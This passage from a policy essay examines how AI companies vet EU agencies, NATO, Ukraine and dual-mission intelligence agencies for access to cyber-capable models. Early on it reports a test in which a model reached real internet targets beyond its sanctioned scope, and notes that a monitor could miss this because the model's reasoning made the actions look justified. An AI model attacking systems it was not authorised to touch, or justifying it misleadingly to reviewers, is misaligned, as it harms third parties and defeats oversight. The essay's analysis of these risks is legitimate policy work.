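The institute stressed that its settings do not reflect how the public uses these models. The settings were closer to those Anthropic's partners had. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) points out that Glasswing members received Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into Fable 5. Partners had less reason than the institute to set the model a near-impossible attack, though red teams do set such tasks.

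Vetting would not have prevented the incident. UK AISI is a friendly government's research body, its purpose was safety testing, and it had full authority over the network it asked the model to attack. Such an applicant would pass any check on identity or intent. It lacked a technical limit on where the model could connect and someone watching the run. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (2026), "You just don't test without monitoring." The institute has since begun building both safeguards and now requires staff to justify internet access for each test.

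Anthropic reports four earlier accidents of its own, in which an evaluation partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it. Experienced testers have therefore let a model reach real targets both by choice and by mistake. The outbound network controls that Anthropic requires for Red Team Access address this risk directly. Defense Access also includes Mythos but doesn't require these controls, although it keeps stricter safeguards on the model.

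Anthropic's monitoring may not catch every accident either. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in one earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. If a model writes that a real server is part of an exercise, a reviewer who reads only its reasoning may believe it.

An accident is more serious when the user is a state. If a government's machines attack a server through an anonymity network, the server's owner will see it as a government attack. UK AISI does not hack foreign networks, and it published what happened within a week. An intelligence agency might stay silent about the same accident, or blame the model for an attack the agency had ordered. Anthropic would struggle to tell an accident from a deliberate attack without the full session records.

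### Invitation or application

Anthropic defended the short list by saying, "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now." In June it added that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without such safeguards. If defenders have only a short head start, it makes sense to use it to protect the code that the most people depend on.

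OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin made the opposite case to reporters in April, saying that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, Axios reported. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview. An attacker who cannot get into a bank may try a regional hospital, and an access list built around the largest software makers leaves the hospital waiting for others to issue patches.

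Access by invitation also favours organisations with connections. Axios reports that organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for access for two months after the launch. A large company or a major ally can get a meeting, while a small country's incident-response team may not know whom to call. Applications are fairer in this respect, though they favour organisations with orderly records and staff to complete the forms. Even OpenAI did not wait for the Five Eyes governments to apply. Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and no company could invite that many one by one.

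Some critics doubt that the restriction achieved much. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the Mythos launch "very much a PR play", though he also thought people were right to panic about the implications. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. If attackers can find the same flaws with models that anyone can use, withholding Mythos mainly slows defenders. But as The Next Web describes it, Fort's demonstration tested only the detection of a single flaw. Mythos had also exploited that flaw without human help, which matters more to an attacker than detecting it.

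A more basic objection is that Anthropic, a private company, decided by itself in April who would get access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, called this "a significant policy posture", since developers had normally widened access as their models improved. Governments that depend on the model had no say, with the partial exception of the United States. An unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House objected in late April when Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120. The official cited the risk of misuse and a shortage of computing power, which might slow the service for federal users such as the National Security Agency.

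About five weeks later, Anthropic expanded the project to roughly 200 participants. It said it had collaborated closely with the US government for several weeks, but not whether the White House had withdrawn its objection. The official's second reason should worry even a trusted ally, because a foreign government could pass every check and still lose its place to an American agency when servers are scarce. The US government's role has since become formal, at least for Specialized Access. A foreign power-grid operator that wants to test its own defences at that level must go through a review involving American officials and describe what it cannot do with the lower tier.

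In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large-scale security projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear from countries outside the first 15. It would also have to decide which governments could join, and government hacking agencies would presumably want to take part.

Under the invitation system, an organisation that Anthropic never contacted had nothing to appeal, because it received neither a refusal nor reasons. Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program at least get a decision, and those who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Refused applicants can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but Anthropic also reviews the new application. The company can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates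 its policies. OpenAI's applicants are no better placed, because its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification. A security firm may have to accept a refusal, but a government will more likely take it up with the US government, which has a say in the top tier and can apply pressure over the lower ones.

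## Access granted to EU agencies, NATO and Ukraine

In May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the EU's institutions still had no access to it, and OpenAI offered them its own models. By November, OpenAI had given access to EU bodies, national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland, NATO, and a ministry in Ukraine. The EU and national agencies fit the companies' rules badly because most of the networks they protect belong to someone else. This makes them harder to vet than their job of protecting networks, rather than breaking into foreign ones, would suggest.

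### OpenAI's offer to the EU

On 11 May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, presented an EU Cyber Action Plan. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI would give European businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview for vetted teams. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue* lists Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish companies BBVA and Telefónica, and the security firm Sophos among those already using the ordinary GPT-5.5.

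These bodies wanted the model for different reasons. A bank or a telephone company wants to find flaws in its own systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of the most powerful models under the EU's AI Act. Newman and Figueiredo (2026), in *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*, reported that OpenAI planned to offer the office both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that access would let the Commission follow the model's deployment closely and deal with security concerns. The AI Office can do much of that on practice systems, so OpenAI did not have to decide which live networks the office could use the model on. According to Cyber Daily, OpenAI also approached ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which does not fit neatly into either group because it helps to secure software that other organisations run.

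The EU seems to have lost little by starting with OpenAI's model. Raconteur reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber tasks and Mythos passed 68.6 per cent. Those tasks test offensive skill, so they are only indirect evidence of how well either model would repair a ministry's software.

### Slower talks with Anthropic

Anthropic had not refused the EU in May, despite Raconteur's headline. The Commission had met the company four or five times without discussing access, and Regnier told reporters the talks were at a "different stage" from those with OpenAI. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* adds that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA about the risks of Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

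Regnier also hinted at legal pressure, saying that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed". According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the office can request access to a model in order to evaluate it, and can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These powers would help the office judge whether Anthropic was managing the risks of Mythos, but would not entitle ENISA to use the model to search the EU's own software for vulnerabilities. The AI Act covers only models that a provider places on the EU market, so a company that kept its model off that market could dispute whether the powers applied.

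The EU had access to Anthropic's top model by 10 September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The recipient was probably ENISA, which had been waiting to join Glasswing since June, when a US export-control directive suspended access to the newest Mythos model.

In its July plan, the Commission accepted that safety may justify restricting such models, but complained that providers often do not explain how they choose who gets access. It plans to publish a "Blueprint for structured access" in the last quarter of 2026. The Blueprint is meant to set criteria for different kinds of European organisation, add security requirements, and plan for a provider or foreign government withdrawing access. OpenAI and Anthropic may ignore it, because it will be guidance.

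The Commission and ENISA know far better than a company in San Francisco what each office in a member state does, so their help in identifying applicants could improve vetting. But the plan's list of possible recipients includes "Member State authorities", which could include intelligence services. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the Commission could hardly inspect an intelligence service to check that its hackers were not using access granted for defence.

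EU agencies have also looked for models that developers cannot withdraw. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that they are evaluating open-weight models on secure infrastructure. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it, so an agency can use the model on its own machines, where the developer cannot read the agency's prompts or cut off its access. In July, ENISA (2026) expected open-weight models to reach a level similar to frontier models within 9 to 12 months, and noted that skilled experts could already get comparable results from older models. A government that dislikes an American company's conditions may therefore have to accept them only temporarily.

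### Which agencies use OpenAI's models

OpenAI described its work with governments on 17 November in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) names the French agency but mentions only "national agencies" in Germany and Poland. It separately describes work by CERT Polska, which is probably the Polish recipient.

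| Body | What it is | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA | The EU's cybersecurity agency, based in Athens, which advises member states and publishes guidance | Found four flaws in software used across EU institutions |
| CERT-EU | The cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions and agencies | Reviewed software together with ENISA |
| ANSSI | France's national cyber agency, under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security | Has access; no details |
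| German agency | Probably the BSI, the federal office for information security | Has access; no details |
| CERT Polska | An incident-response team in NASK, a state research institute | Helped find six flaws in router software |

The German agency's name is missing, which matters because "national agency" with cyber expertise could describe either the BSI or ZITiS. The interior ministry oversees both, but the BSI's main job is cyber defence, while ZITiS develops interception and decryption tools for the police and domestic intelligence. In Poland, one of the three national response teams, CERT Polska, belongs to a civilian research institute, and the other two belong to the domestic security agency and the armed forces. If OpenAI approved "Poland" rather than CERT Polska alone, it may have given the model to those two bodies as well.

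### The review of 27 software projects

ENISA and CERT-EU published the most detailed results from the civilian agencies in a November report. They reviewed 27 software projects using several frontier models, including OpenAI's, and tools such as a security plug-in for Codex. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the potential issues and confirmed 95 per cent (about 84) as real. The review covered source code, not live applications, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026), citing another outlet, The Defiant.

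A high confirmation rate is valuable because maintainers, many of them volunteers, waste hours on false reports. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, published in April, gives an earlier figure for comparison. XBOW, an automated testing system, sent nearly 1,060 reports to companies through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, and the companies had confirmed and resolved 130 of them. Some of the others may not have been processed yet, so the gap between the two projects may be smaller than it looks.

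The 95 per cent figure covers only the issues that maintainers assessed. It does not count any flaws the models missed or any false alarms the agencies' own staff had already discarded. A real flaw in source code may also be harmless in use. For example, a function that mishandles long filenames poses no risk if the finished program never calls it. Only a test on a running system would show whether such a flaw is harmful.

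Limiting the review to source code made permission simpler. Reading published code doesn't require access to the servers running it, so ENISA and CERT-EU could check software that hospitals and ministries use without asking each of them. Testing live applications would have required consent from every operator.

ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and fixes are available for all four. CERT Polska used the models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system on routers made by MikroTik, a Latvian company. CERT Polska's researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had seen.

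Intelligence agencies also want such flaws. In 2017 WikiLeaks published CIA documents that described an exploit for MikroTik routers. An agency with a hacking unit might have kept one of the six flaws for its own operations, but CERT Polska had no such unit to supply. Published fixes are good evidence that a user did defensive work with the model, and outsiders can check them, but they don't prove that the user reported everything it found. This limitation matters little for ENISA or CERT Polska, but it matters a great deal for an agency that also carries out cyberattacks.

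### Protecting systems that belong to others

OpenAI restricts Daybreak users to their own team's internal security work, on systems they own or have permission to test. A national cyber agency that followed this rule strictly could examine little more than its own office network, but its task is far larger. The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, covers 18 sectors, including energy, hospitals, drinking water, banking and food, and private companies own many of the systems in them.

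CERT-EU fits the rule even less well. An EU regulation tasks it with supporting the security of other EU bodies, and OpenAI does not count services for others as internal work. OpenAI designed its partner programme for security companies, systems integrators and specialist firms with their own customers, so CERT-EU, which acts under a legal mandate, is an awkward fit there too.

OpenAI may have agreed separate terms with these agencies. It may also interpret "internal" broadly, so that an agency can work for the whole public sector of its country or of the EU. That would solve ENISA's problem but create a worse one, because a state's hacking unit is also part of its public sector, and defenders could pass flaws to it as internal use.

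An AI company could adopt a narrower rule based on NIS2, which allows national response teams to scan the publicly reachable systems of organisations in the covered sectors without asking first, provided that the scan is non-intrusive, does not disrupt the service, and is done to warn the organisation about what it finds. A more thorough scan requires a request from the organisation. Under the same rule, a national agency could use the model to look for outdated servers across a country's hospitals under its legal mandate, but it would need a hospital's request before trying an exploit there.

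Asking for consent takes time, and a hospital that loses its patient records at night may have nobody available to sign a form, but agencies can sign agreements in advance. A consent rule would also help separate defence from espionage, because an intelligence service with a warrant to enter a foreign network will not ask the owner for permission or send them a list of repairs.

The rule does not help with research like CERT Polska's, because a team that tests a router in its own laboratory needs nobody else's consent. For such research, the company would need the agency to promise to report flaws to the manufacturer by a set deadline. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules for approved users make such a promise a condition of access.

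### NATO's communications agency

NATO is a harder case because its members' armed forces carry out cyberattacks. In March 2026 OpenAI was considering a deal to supply AI to NATO's unclassified networks, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that the talks covered all of NATO's networks, but a spokesperson corrected him.

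By November, NATO's core institutions had access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models through the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA). The NCIA is a natural choice because it buys, runs and defends the alliance's computer networks. Naming it also identifies the account holder more clearly than "NATO" does. It is less clear who else can use the models, because the NCIA is passing access on to others and "core institutions" could mean the civilian headquarters in Brussels, the military commands, or both.

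The distinction matters less for NATO than for a state because the alliance has no hacking force of its own. To attack a network, it relies on members that volunteer their national units. However, officers at NATO's military commands plan operations with those units. A flaw that NATO's defenders find in widely used software could reach a national hacking team through ordinary cooperation between allies, even if no one shares a login.

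OpenAI reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, or around 10 billion a day. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. People cannot type or read that much, so most of it must come from automated agents. These typically resend much of their earlier work to the model at each step, so the amount of distinct material is much smaller than the total. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the period. "Up to" suggests a peak rather than an ordinary month.

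The number shows only that NATO uses the models heavily. Zorz reports flaws and fixes for ENISA and CERT Polska, but no equivalent result for NATO. The NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, talked about understanding costs, comparing competing products and making better purchasing decisions, which suggests that NATO is still working out what it is paying for. At this volume, human reviewers could read only a tiny sample even if NATO let OpenAI keep every prompt, so any monitoring for misuse has to rely almost entirely on automated checks.

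### Crossed Swords and authorised attacks

From 2 to 6 November, participants in the Crossed Swords exercise used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn organised the exercise. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as training in offensive cyber operations combined with kinetic operations, which use physical force. OpenAI helped the participants with their agents, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026).

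Attacks in an exercise, like penetration tests, are lawful because whoever controls the systems has authorised them. The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, defines illegal access as entering a computer system "without right". These exercises take place on a cyber range, a closed environment where the organisers build simulated networks, such as a copy of a power station's controls. The organisers control every machine on the range, so their invitation gives the teams the right to attack. They also decide which machines are targets and when the attack must stop.

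Crossed Swords is a simpler case than ENISA under OpenAI's rules, which require authorisation. Its organisers can list every system in the authorised scope and prove that the owner agreed, which no agency could do for all of Europe's hospitals. An attack exercise can therefore fully meet the requirement, which protects the owners of the systems being attacked but was not written to address what the attackers are training for.

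Even outsiders' safety depends on how well the organisers seal the range. The UK AI Security Institute also had full authority over its test network in July, but Mythos 5 still reached real targets through the internet. A Daybreak model runs in OpenAI's or Amazon's data centres, so the range needs at least one outside connection. The organisers can limit that connection to the model's own address and store whatever tools the agents need on the range. Both Zorz and Fox and Lion mention the organisers' emphasis on human oversight, but neither explains whether a person had to approve each step of an attack or merely watched.

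OpenAI can reasonably argue that defenders need skilled attackers to train against. The CCDCOE started Crossed Swords in 2016 partly to prepare the attacking team for Locked Shields, its large defensive exercise. This explains the hacking, but explains less well why it is combined with physical force. A team that practises shutting off a building's cameras before troops go in is preparing for war rather than testing its own side's security. NATO's members may lawfully train for this, and many people will think they should, but it goes beyond the work OpenAI listed when it announced the NATO grant, such as reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity and testing fixes.

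### What participants can take home

Participants in such an exercise normally come from national forces and return to them afterwards. Several NATO members openly maintain offensive cyber units. The CCDCOE is also separate from NATO's command structure, and its members include countries outside the alliance, such as Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. Vetting the NCIA would therefore not cover everyone who might train in Tallinn.

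After five days of building agents, participants leave knowing how to split an intrusion into tasks that a model can handle, where the agents tend to fail, and which decisions a human should keep. No access rule can remove this knowledge, and trying to would make little sense because allies hold exercises to learn from each other.

An AI agent consists of a model and ordinary code that sends the model instructions, runs the tools the model calls and stores the results. The model stays on OpenAI's servers, but the surrounding code can be copied, and a programmer can usually connect it to another model with modest changes. If ENISA's forecast is right, open-weight models will match the frontier models of July 2026 between April and July 2027. A force that took its agents' code home from Tallinn could then run the agents on an open-weight model without OpenAI's approval, filters or logs, though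 they might perform less well than on the newer model they were built for.

Exploits can be shared just as easily. Unless the flaw was planted for the exercise, an exploit will also work on other copies of the product until their owners install a patch.

Organisers could reduce the leakage by allowing access only from exercise machines, keeping the agents' code on the range and wiping everything at the end. They could also let participants keep the code for coordinating agents but not the exploits. Zorz and Fox and Lion report no such limits, and OpenAI's general rules for Daybreak cover who uses the model but not who keeps what it has helped to write.

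### A civilian ministry in a state at war

In September, OpenAI gave Ukraine access to Daybreak so that its teams could find vulnerabilities, test patches and protect critical infrastructure, according to *OpenAI Gives Ukraine Daybreak AI Tools to Defend Critical Infrastructure* (Abdullahi, 2026). The Ministry of Digital Transformation uses it to defend civilian infrastructure.

Few countries need such help more than Ukraine. In December 2023, Russian hackers shut down Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers. Earlier attacks had cut off electricity. A delay of several months while a company refines its vetting therefore harms Ukraine, and a cautious refusal could leave hospitals and power stations exposed.

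The recipient is a civilian ministry with ties to Ukraine's war effort. It is best known for Diia, an app through which Ukrainians carry identity documents and use public services. In February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, its then minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly called for volunteers to join an "IT Army", which went on to attack Russian websites. The ministry later helped to found Brave1, a programme that supports companies making military technology, and Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026. Know-your-business procedures are good at checking an organisation's legal status, but that check would miss the ministry's closest ties to the war. These ties do not suggest that the ministry misuses Daybreak.

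Like ENISA, the ministry has to protect systems it does not own. Power companies and telephone operators run their own networks, and Ukraine's national incident-response team belongs to a separate state service. The ministry can either work on other organisations' systems or pass the model's results to them. In both cases the findings spread through a government whose civilian and military staff have cooperated closely for years.

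The ministry's team might find a flaw in an industrial controller that runs pumps in a Ukrainian waterworks and is also used at a Russian fuel depot. Reporting the flaw to the manufacturer would eventually lead to a patch for both, so Ukraine might prefer to protect its waterworks quietly and leave the depot vulnerable. An attack on a depot that supplies the Russian army could be legitimate under Ukrainian law, and probably under the laws of war. The depot's owner would not have agreed to it, so the attack would have "proper authorization" under OpenAI's policy only if the company accepts a belligerent state's authority in place of the owner's consent.

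Denying Ukraine access because of this possibility would do more harm than good. Ukraine already has capable hackers, and its water and power companies badly need better defences. Limiting the tier of access would be more sensible, since Red would add much more to Ukraine's ability to attack than to the routine repairs that Blue already supports.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The public accounts of these grants do not specify which tier each recipient received. OpenAI says NATO receives "advanced cybersecurity models", which suggests Red, since Blue includes no specialised cyber models. There is no similar clue for Ukraine or the national agencies. The accounts also omit how OpenAI checked the recipients, whether it asked about hacking units elsewhere in the same government, and who can add users after approval.

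It is equally unclear what OpenAI logs. The company can count the tokens NATO uses without keeping NATO's prompts, so the published total does not show whether anyone at OpenAI can see what the tokens were used for. The accounts do not mention whether any of these governments obtained zero data retention. They also do not mention any limit on targets, duty to report flaws, or event that would end a government's access.

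Some secrecy makes sense, because a list of the Ukrainian systems the ministry is testing would help Russia choose its targets. NATO has similar reasons to keep details of its networks secret. Those reasons do not justify withholding the name of the German agency, the tier each government holds, or whether a recipient must report the flaws it finds. OpenAI has already published comparable terms for American public bodies, including the tier they are promised, the price and the end date.

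## Agencies that both defend and attack

Most of the European agencies that received OpenAI's models in 2026 protect networks and do not break into other people's. But each of the Five Eyes governments, which OpenAI approached in April, has a signals-intelligence agency that both protects networks at home and spies by intercepting communications and entering foreign computers. A company that approves one of these agencies for defensive work cannot easily keep the results from the agency's hackers.

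### How states arrange the two missions

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that defends networks. It advises companies and helps them through serious attacks. A separate body founded in 2020, the National Cyber Force, carries out offensive operations. Its *About us* page names GCHQ, the defence ministry, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and a defence research laboratory as partners, all of which lend staff to a single command. The Force operates continually in support of the armed forces and foreign policy, according to its *Responsible cyber power in practice*. The UK government describes the Force as working alongside the NCSC, and GCHQ supplies people to both.

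In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects the government's classified and military networks. Cyber Command carries out military cyberattacks. General Joshua Rudd leads both (Paganini, *CISA Deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*, 2026). In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended separate leaders for the two organizations and moving the NSA's defenders into a separate agency. Obama did neither, and in 2016 the NSA merged its spying and defensive directorates. In 2019 the NSA again gave defense its own directorate, called the Cybersecurity Directorate.

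The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* describes a joint NSA and Cyber Command task force that will assess how to run commercial AI models safely on the most highly classified systems. A Cyber Command officer leads the work, and most of the expertise comes from the AI Security Center, which the NSA founded to protect AI systems. By contrast, the US civilian cyber defense agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and has no mandate to hack abroad.

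A 2019 Canadian law gives the country's signals-intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the tasks of foreign intelligence, cyber defence and "active" operations, which can disrupt a foreign target that has not attacked Canada. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which companies and hospitals call for help, is a branch of CSE. The law separates defence from attack more through permissions than through staffing, since an active operation needs the defence minister's approval and the foreign minister's consent.

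France and Germany assign cyber defense and attack to different agencies. ANSSI in France and the BSI in Germany defend networks, while each country's foreign intelligence service (the DGSE and the BND) and armed forces do the hacking. Poland uses both the separate and combined models, because CERT Polska is civilian but the armed forces' response team belongs to the military Cyber Command. The command's head, General Karol Molenda, acknowledged in May that Poland has offensive teams ready to act if politicians decide to use them, according to Defence24's *NATO allies rethink cyber posture amid growing attacks*.

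| Defender | Who hacks abroad | Legal mandate | Shared staff | Shared tools | Common command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: NCSC | GCHQ, MI6, National Cyber Force | One Act of 1994 gives GCHQ both missions | GCHQ staffs the NCSC and part of the Force | Not public; a joint process handles flaws | Partly: GCHQ runs the NCSC and shares control of the Force |
| United States: NSA | NSA, Cyber Command | Separate laws for intelligence and military operations | Yes | Yes, with a joint AI task force | Yes, one general |
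| United States: CISA | None of its own | Civilian protection only | No | Exchanges findings with the NSA | No |
| Canada: Centre for Cyber Security | CSE, also in support of the armed forces | One Act, with separate ministerial approvals | One employer | Not public | Yes, the head of CSE |
| France: ANSSI | DGSE, armed forces | Separate | Separate | Joint centre exchanges information on attacks | No |
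| Germany: BSI | BND, armed forces | Separate | Separate | Joint centre exchanges information on attacks | No |

### The argument against vetting the whole agency

Because a security flaw is information, a defender in a dual-mission agency who finds one can easily share it with a colleague. Defenders are usually allowed to do this, and some rules require it. That colleague may hold a warrant that makes it lawful, under domestic law, to break into a foreign network. An agency may therefore pass a company's checks on its identity, purpose and authorisation and still use what the company's model finds in an attack.

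A description of a software flaw can fit into a paragraph, and the person who passes it on still has it. Anthropic lets an administrator add only members of the named team, which keeps the agency's hackers off the account, but a team member can still tell them about the flaw in conversation.

Hackers who know about a flaw still need an exploit that works on the version their target runs, a route to that machine, and malware that stays hidden once inside. Preparing all this could take specialists weeks or months, which gave the target some protection. Models that write exploits have reduced that protection, and agencies that both defend and attack already employ the specialists.

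The copy also loses value, though slowly, once the manufacturer releases a patch. The NSA kept a Windows exploit called EternalBlue for years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of the exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, hackers whom the United States and Britain linked to North Korea used the leaked exploit in WannaCry, malware that disabled hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. Since outsiders could do that after a patch, an agency's own hackers could make good use of a flaw in the weeks before one.

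### When defenders share what they find

American policy goes furthest in requiring defenders to share the flaws they find with other agencies. The US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Policy, published in 2017, covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. An agency that finds one submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other participants, including the CIA and the Pentagon. They have five working days to claim an interest. The process lets every department argue for or against telling the manufacturer, but the government's hackers can learn of a flaw found by civilian defenders before the manufacturer does.

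Britain leaves more to discretion. NCSC representatives take part in every stage of GCHQ's decisions about what to do with a flaw, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. Because defenders and intelligence staff sit on the same panels, the NCSC could hardly keep a serious discovery from the rest of GCHQ.

Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, argued in 2018 that this closeness makes Britain safer. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Levy reasons that if the NCSC were independent, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say over them.

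Levy is probably right about the flaws that spies find. With vetted access, however, the NCSC finds the flaws, and GCHQ learns of them early through the same arrangement that gives the NCSC a voice over GCHQ's secrets. A government may reasonably think this exchange worthwhile, but an AI company that has promised the public to support only defence cannot check that it is keeping that promise.

Defensive and offensive agencies that are formally separate may also work together. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published internal documents indicating that the BSI, Germany's cyber defence agency, had contributed code to the federal police's surveillance software, although it had publicly denied such cooperation. An organisation chart would not have shown this link. The French and German joint centres also bring defenders and intelligence officers together, because a country under attack needs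 both.

### Whose permission counts

Canadian law is unusually explicit in letting the defence minister authorise hacking abroad even if another Canadian law, or the law of a foreign country, forbids it. Britain's Intelligence Services Act of 1994 protects officials from liability in Britain for acts abroad that a minister has authorised. German law allows the BND, the foreign intelligence service, to enter foreigners' computers abroad under certain conditions. French law lets state services enter the systems from which a serious attack on the country comes, so even a country with separate agencies for attack and defence can treat some intrusions as defence. None of these laws requires consent from the computer's owner, who often lives in a country where the intrusion is a crime.

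Whether such an operation breaks an AI company's rules depends on how the rules are worded. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy leaves the question open. Anthropic's current Usage Policy forbids users from discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation, so a minister's approval is not enough. However, Anthropic can agree to different terms in a contract with a government customer.

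Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, from the time of its Claude 3 models, describes exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as detecting sabotage campaigns. Anthropic kept its ban on "malicious cyber operations", though few agencies would describe their own operations that way. The exceptions covered only models that Anthropic placed at a lower level of risk, so they give little idea of the terms for Mythos.

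Secrecy laws may also prevent officials from answering a company's questions about authorisation. For example, a British official who told an American company which foreign network a team was preparing to enter would probably commit a crime under the Official Secrets Act.

### Reasons to approve these agencies anyway

A company cannot guarantee that only the defenders will benefit, but this does not mean it should refuse access. Dual-mission agencies often employ their country's most skilled defenders, partly because people who know how to break into networks know what to look for in their own. These defenders can also use intelligence about attacks that foreign services are still preparing, while a purely civilian agency has to request that intelligence from someone else.

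Joint work can also speed up fixes. If the NCSC confirms a flaw, its colleagues at GCHQ may know whether a foreign service is already using it, and the manufacturer can then decide how quickly to act. The NCSC reports serious flaws, including a major one it disclosed to Microsoft, according to Lawfare. Refusing access could deprive the public of discoveries like that one.

How much the hackers gain depends on what they could do before. The NSA was finding and exploiting flaws long before language models existed, so access might change its abilities less than those of a state with thirty hackers and no exploit developers. But a large agency also has the staff and computing power to use the model against far more targets. Neither factor is decisive, but a company should ask about both, because a check on the applicant's legal identity doesn't cover its existing skills or its resources.

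Preferring countries with separate agencies does not solve the problem either, because ANSSI or the BSI could pass a flaw to an intelligence service as easily as the NCSC could. Separation does help with the contract, since the company can name one legal body as the user and cut it off if it breaks the terms. A contract with GCHQ or the NSA has to allow some parts of the organisation to use the model and exclude others.

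### How governments decide whether to report a flaw

A vulnerability equities process is a government procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw for repair or keep it for spying and attacks. "Equities" are the interests at stake. According to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*, the United States published its process on 15 November 2017, and the United Kingdom published its own about a year later.

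Under the American criteria, officials first consider the harm from leaving a flaw open, which depends on how widely people use the product, how likely other attackers are to find and exploit the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a patch. Officials weigh this harm against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, and ask whether the government could get the same result another way. They also consider the consequences for American companies and foreign relations. Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, lead the process so that no single agency controls it. A board with representatives from ten departments and agencies decides disputed cases.

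Britain presumes that disclosing a flaw serves the national interest. GCHQ then asks whether disclosure would lead to a repair, how badly the intelligence agencies need the flaw, and how much risk the public would run if it stayed secret. To keep a flaw secret, GCHQ needs "a clear and overriding national security benefit", according to *The Equities Process* by IPCO, the office of the commissioner who oversees the British agencies' use of intrusive powers. A technical panel considers each case first and can send it up to a board and then to an oversight committee. The NCSC's chief executive helps review decisions to keep flaws secret, and GCHQ reviews every decision again within twelve months.

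GCHQ (2018) acknowledged that it keeps some software flaws secret. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, welcomed this openness but objected that the people who decide which flaws to keep secret seem to come almost exclusively from the intelligence community. An AI company relying on the process would therefore be relying mainly on the agency it was trying to vet.

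Few results have been published. The NSA announced in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used those flaws before disclosing them. For 2023, the office of the US Director of National Intelligence counted 39 disclosed flaws, ten of which the government had considered in earlier years. It did not publish how many flaws the government had kept secret.

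### Where flaws found with a company's model would fall

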